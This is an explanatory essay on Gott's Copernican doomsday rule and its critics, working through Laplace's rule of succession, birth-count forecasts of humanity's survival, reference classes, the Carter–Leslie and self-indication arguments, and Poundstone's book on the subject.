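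Monton and Kierland get Gott's exact odds from an argument by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Suppose the visitor misread the first stopwatch, and it shows ten years instead of ten minutes. If he knows nothing about geysers, he should be willing to keep the numbers in his forecast and change the unit from minutes to years. Jaynes showed that requiring a prior to stay the same under every such change of scale leads to 1/T. Monton and Kierland call this "a beautiful result" but think it seldom applies exactly, since people usually know some limit, such as that no geyser on Earth will outlast the Sun.

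The stopwatch test is also weaker than Jaynes's requirement. If the prior for geysers now erupting were 1/T² instead of 1/T, each would have a 25% chance of lasting as long again, whether its age was measured in minutes or years. That forecast also passes the test but differs from Gott's. Jaynes gets a single answer because he requires the prior density itself to stay the same, not just the forecasts drawn from it.

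Monton and Kierland add that Caves also makes an assumption, that things begin at a steady rate throughout time. If every geyser in the park is erupting now, long-lived ones are no more likely to be found, and his cancellation fails. It also fails if visitors tend to arrive at a particular stage of an eruption. These are fair points about geysers and shops, but they do not justify the forecasts for the six dogs, since no plausible sampling of dogs gives a ten-year-old even odds of reaching twenty.

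### Laplace's sunrises

Ord's calculation with an unknown hazard rate has a much older counterpart in the work of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which also needs no random visitor. Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the Sun will rise tomorrow if the only evidence is that it has risen every day so far. Suppose it rises each day with some fixed probability p, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The chance of n sunrises in a row is the average of pⁿ over all those values:

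∫₀¹ pⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

The chance of n + m sunrises in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of m more sunrises after n have occurred:

P(m more, given n) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

With m = 1 this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), known as Laplace's rule of succession. If m is Y times n and n is large, the extra 1s hardly matter and the formula becomes 1/(1 + Y), which is Gott's rule.

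The prior for the length of the run is hidden in the assumption about p. The chance that the run ends after exactly k sunrises is

1/(k + 1) − 1/(k + 2) = 1/((k + 1)(k + 2))

For large k this is very nearly 1/k², the prior that Caves identified. Laplace counts in whole days, so his probabilities add up to 1 and Buch's complaint about infinite totals does not apply. The observer's arrival time does not matter either, since someone who had counted every sunrise from the first would get the same answer. Gott's odds come entirely from the assumption that every p is equally likely.

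That assumption is only one way to express ignorance about p, and ignorance alone does not determine which to use. Let q = 1 − p be the daily chance that the Sun fails to rise. Someone could treat all values of the square root of q as equally likely, instead of all values of q. This puts more weight on very small risks, which raises the chance that a long run will last as long again from 50% to about 71%.

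In his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the Sun would rise the next day. The same formula gives an even chance that it will fail to rise at some point in the next 5,000 years. Laplace added that the odds are far better for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons and sees that nothing at present can interrupt it. Astronomers now also know that the Sun has enough hydrogen in its core for about another five billion years.

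## How long humanity will last

Astronomers can forecast the Sun's end because they understand how stars burn and can observe millions of others, but humanity is the only intelligent species anyone has observed. Gott thinks his rule is most suitable in such cases, where no table of lifetimes exists to give a better prediction. He takes *Homo sapiens* to be about 200,000 years old. Dividing and multiplying that age by 39 gives a 95% chance that the species will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

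The implied total lifespan is 205,000 to 8 million years, which Gott compares with the fossil record. *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years, the Neanderthals about 300,000, and the average mammal species 2 million. In his spaceflight paper, Gott also makes a forecast from the mammals alone. If mammal species die out at a constant rate, one picked at random has a 95% chance of lasting between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years. He calls the similarity to his Copernican forecast "sobering", but only the upper limits are close. Based on the mammal figures, humanity has even odds of lasting another 1.4 million years, against 200,000 under Gott's rule, and extinction within 5,100 years is about ten times less likely.

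### Counting births

Poundstone counts lives instead of years. Measuring in years treats a year in the Stone Age and a year in the present century as equally likely times to be alive. He rejects this in a passage of his Vox essay reprinted in BroBible's *Expert Predicts The Human Race Will Become Extinct*. The population has exploded in the past few millennia, so a random human probably lives at a crowded time. He imagines a list of everyone who has ever lived or will live, in order of birth. Half of them must be in the first half of the list, however long it turns out to be.

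The choice matters because births are spread unevenly over human history. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* dates the beginning of the species to 190,000 BC and estimates that 117 billion people have been born since. Only about 7% of them were born before 50,000 BC, although that period covers nearly three quarters of human history. People alive in 2022 make up another 7%.

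Gott's own forecast, based on births, had a 95% range of 12 to 18,000 more years, and the lower limit passed in 2005. Both limits imply that past births equal roughly 460 years of births at the current rate, as they would with 60 billion births so far and 130 million a year. Bostrom uses the same 60 billion in *The Doomsday Argument* but gives the range as 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion more births.

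Poundstone starts from about 100 billion births so far and 130 million a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 769 years, which he states as about 760. Humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within that time and an equal chance of lasting longer, possibly much longer.

More recent figures change the date. *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED that uses United Nations data, gives a 2026 population of 8.30 billion and 16.0 births per thousand people, or about 133 million births a year. Adding the births since 2022 to the Population Reference Bureau's total gives about 117.6 billion people ever born.

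That total may be far too high. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) estimates 66 billion, with a plausible range of 54 to 83 billion. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about life expectancy. The Population Reference Bureau assumes it was 10 to 12 years for most of history, which requires about 80 births a year per thousand people to maintain a population. Random Lives found no documented population with a life expectancy that low over a sustained period. It assumes 24 years for farming societies, which roughly halves the birth rate.

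| Source for births so far | Births so far | Births a year | Even odds of extinction within | 95% range for the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poundstone | 100 billion | 130 million | 769 years | 20 to 30,000 years |
| Population Reference Bureau, updated to 2026 | 117.6 billion | 133 million | 885 years | 23 to 34,500 years |
| Random Lives | 66 billion | 133 million | 495 years | 13 to 19,400 years |

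The lower estimate almost restores Gott's 1993 range. Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years*, which uses 117 billion births so far, gives a different figure only because it assigns the whole 5% risk of error to the chance that we are unusually early. Its upper limit on future births is therefore 19 times the births so far instead of 39.

### When the birth rate changes

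The Danish physicist Holger Bech Nielsen, who arrived at the doomsday argument independently, pointed out that a sharp fall in the birth rate would postpone doomsday. If births settled at a tenth of today's number, another 117.6 billion would take about 8,800 years. Bostrom notes that a drastic fall in population, or much longer lives, would make Gott's odds compatible with survival for millions of years.

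If births fell by 1% every year, all future births would add up to only about 13 billion. With any permanent decline faster than about 0.11% a year, there would never be another 117.6 billion births, so the even-odds point in births would not correspond to any date.

Poundstone finds it hard to interpret Nielsen's point optimistically, since a falling birth rate might mean that a catastrophe had left only a handful of survivors. But births can also fall because people choose smaller families. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports the 2024 United Nations projection that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026). They think world fertility may fall below replacement level this year, for the first time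 in history.

Growth in annual births has the opposite effect. *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity*, a recent forum post, imagines a rice farmer in China in AD 180, when about 58.3 billion people had been born and 19.2 million more were born each year. At that rate, the total would double by 3210. According to the Population Reference Bureau's figures, it doubled around 2019. The farmer's count of past births was correct, but because he assumed a constant rate, his even-odds date was almost 1,200 years too late.

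### The clocks disagree

Gott's rule gives humanity a 769/200,769 chance, or about 0.4%, of dying out within Poundstone's 769 years when it is applied to years, but a 50% chance when it is applied to births. Applied to years, the rule also gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving another 200,000 years. At 130 million births a year, that would mean 26 trillion more births, and the chance of reaching that number is about 0.4% when the rule is applied to births.

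The two forecasts cannot both be right, and Gott's own premise favours the birth clock. He assumes that he is a random intelligent observer, and in New Scientist he tells readers that they probably live in a century with a high population because most people do. But his forecast of 5,100 to 7.8 million years assumes that a reader's date of birth is a random draw from the calendar, which it is not if most people live in high-population centuries.

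In the same article, Gott bases his argument about space travel on the number of people. Colonising the Galaxy would multiply the population by about a billion, so anyone alive now would be among the first billionth of all humans. He puts the chance of that at one in a billion. Some people expect intelligent machines or genetic engineering to secure a long future. Gott replies by asking why they are not themselves machines or genetically engineered.

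*Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption*, an online essay, considers sampling observations instead of births. Many people in the past died as infants and observed very little, so they would count for less. Observations could be measured in years of life. Random Lives' population estimates add up to roughly 1.8 trillion years lived so far, and today's population adds 8.3 billion every year. At that rate, humanity would have even odds of lasting only about another 215 years. The dispute over ancient birth rates hardly affects this figure, because it depends on how many people were alive rather than how many were born.

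### Who counts as human

Any such count needs a reference class, the group of which observers may consider themselves random members. Scientific American raises the questions of why this class should exclude Neanderthals or intelligent aliens, and whether humanity would have ended if people gradually turned into cyborgs.

The date chosen for the start of humanity matters little if the forecast counts births. Random Lives estimates that starting 300,000 years ago instead of 200,000 would add only about a billion people. The same change would make every forecast in years 50% longer. The definition of humanity's end matters far more. If the descendants of *Homo sapiens* do not count as human, the argument could correctly predict the end of humanity even if no one died in a catastrophe.

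A commenter on the forum post would restrict the reference class to people who think about such arguments, and dates the first of them to 1970. Measured in years, this gives the class even odds of ending by 2082. The post's author replies that such a class could end simply because people lost interest.

Other critics reject the assumption of random sampling altogether. In *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, published in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Mark Greenberg argues that people often mistake whatever happens to be nearby for a random sample, and that no one has grounds to treat themselves as one. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who finds a class of intelligent observers hard to justify "outside a religious image where souls wait for God to choose their bodies".

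This is a serious objection because no physical process picked a person's place in the birth order the way a hand picks a ball from an urn. Defenders answer that the randomness describes a person's ignorance of that place. But nearly everyone knows what century they live in, though most have to look up how many people came before them.

### The Carter–Leslie argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument before Gott but was reluctant to publish it. John Leslie published it in 1989. Their version uses the same idea of random sampling as Gott's, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption, but it starts from a prior.

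Suppose the only possibilities are that 200 billion people will ever be born or that 200 trillion will, and that they seem equally likely beforehand. Someone then learns that he is about the 117 billionth. If his place is random, the likelihood of that exact rank is 1 in 200 billion under the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion under the larger. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the smaller total:

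(½ × 1/200 billion) / (½ × 1/200 billion + ½ × 1/200 trillion) = 1000/1001

The chance of an early end has risen from 50% to 99.9%. The exact rank makes no difference, provided it is below 200 billion. Bostrom starts with a prior of only 5% for the smaller total and still gets about 98%. Someone who began 99.9% sure of the larger total would end up with roughly even odds.

Carter and Leslie's argument therefore shifts probability towards smaller total numbers of humans, by an amount that depends on the prior, and gives no date. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) accepts that the argument weakens if the world is indeterministic and the number of people who will ever live is not yet settled. He wants readers to raise their estimates of the threats to humanity and work harder to reduce them. A successful disarmament treaty, for example, would raise the prior probability of long survival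 and so the posterior, but it would not change the result of Gott's formula, whose only input is the number of births so far.

### Evidence from existing at all

The self-indication assumption removes the shift. It holds that a person's existence is itself evidence for hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. The larger total has a thousand times as many people, so it gains a factor of 1,000 before anyone considers birth order. The birth rank then takes the factor away:

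½ × 200 billion × 1/200 billion = ½
½ × 200 trillion × 1/200 trillion = ½

The same cancellation that Caves found for long-lasting things makes the two totals equally likely again. Olum supports the assumption for humanity by arguing that possible observers should count alongside actual ones. With Gott's vague prior, which is proportional to 1/N for a total of N births, the assumption leaves a posterior that is also proportional to 1/N. The posterior's probabilities add up to infinity, so it gives no odds for humanity's future.

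The assumption favors a theory in which the universe contains a trillion times as many observers as its rival by a trillion to one, before anyone has made any astronomical observations. Many people find that as hard to accept as the doomsday argument. A person who rejects both the assumption and the doomsday argument has to explain what is wrong with treating himself as a random human, and there is no agreed explanation.

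### Bostrom's case against Gott

Bostrom thinks every version of the doomsday argument fails, but he considers Gott's simply incorrect and Leslie's a great improvement. His main complaint is that Gott leaves out the prior probability, an estimate based on other information. He imagines a terrorist who is ready to blow up Stonehenge that night and would be foolish to estimate its chances of survival from its age alone. Gott could restrict the rule to cases where nobody has other relevant information, but then it would not apply to humanity, because people know a great deal about its prospects.

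This is a strong objection to treating 50% as the actual chance of extinction within 760 years. Even without a table of extinct civilisations, there is some evidence. Newberry reports in *How many lives does the future hold* that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the age of our species to estimate the natural risk of extinction, and suggested that it is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. That comes to less than 1% over 760 years. The estimate is of little use for judging dangers that humans have created, since almost all of our species' 200,000 years passed before any of them existed, but it does mean that nearly all the risk in Poundstone's forecast would have to come from those dangers.

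Bostrom's other objection is that Gott neglects a bias towards long-lasting things. This objection has less force for humanity than for the Berlin Wall, because no human could have observed the species before it began or after it ended. It regains that force if other intelligent species exist, or if one accepts the self-indication assumption.

### Poundstone's verdict

Although Poundstone had expected to find a mistake, his book defends the argument against twelve of the most common refutations, as Leon reports.

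Some popular refutations are indeed weak. One is that a birth rank cannot cause an extinction. It can still be evidence about one, just as the number on a ball drawn from an urn is evidence about how many balls the urn holds without determining it. Another is that a caveman using the same reasoning would have predicted doom far too soon. He would have, but the rule allows for a few such failures. On the Population Reference Bureau's figures, the 95% upper limit has already proved too low for the first 2.9 billion people, or one fortieth of everyone born so far.

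The objection about the missing prior is harder to answer. Poundstone is right that half of all people must be in the first half of his list, but this does not imply that someone who knows he is roughly the 100 billionth has a 50% chance of being among them. That conclusion also requires a prior with no typical scale. Poundstone maintains that Gott's version is free of error, but this is true only if that prior is granted.

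In his FAQ, Poundstone adds that the forecast is not very shocking. Anyone who thinks seriously about nuclear war, bioterrorism, climate change and AI may feel that a 50 percent chance of surviving another 760 years is pretty good. In the book, he writes that people are often relieved when he tells them the figure, because it means that nobody they know will be affected.

His inputs give humanity an almost 12% chance of dying out within a century. The forum post, using more births, gets 8% by 2100 and compares this with the 6% that experts gave in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The agreement is weak support because, as the post notes, the experts knew of the doomsday argument and it had influenced them to some extent. The comparison also works differently in Leslie's version, where the known dangers belong in the prior and the birth rank raises the estimated risk further.

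Poundstone reports that Bostrom puts the chance of long-term survival at about three in four and does not believe a doomsday shift is justified. If long-term survival meant 200 trillion births and the alternative meant 200 billion, the shift would reduce that chance from 75% to 0.3%.

Reviewers mostly judged the book as popular writing. Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review but thought there was "perhaps less than meets the eye", because the results are always probabilities. Leon found it fun and energetic but lacking in focus. RealClearBooks' *How Much Time Do We Have Left?* praised Poundstone for arguing persuasively for one side and then the other.

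Poundstone ends the book by suggesting that humanity may have to earn a long future by becoming wiser, kinder and more careful. He writes, "The first rule of defying the odds is to never deny the odds." That advice fits Leslie's version better than the one he defends, because greater care can change a prior probability but not the number of people already born.
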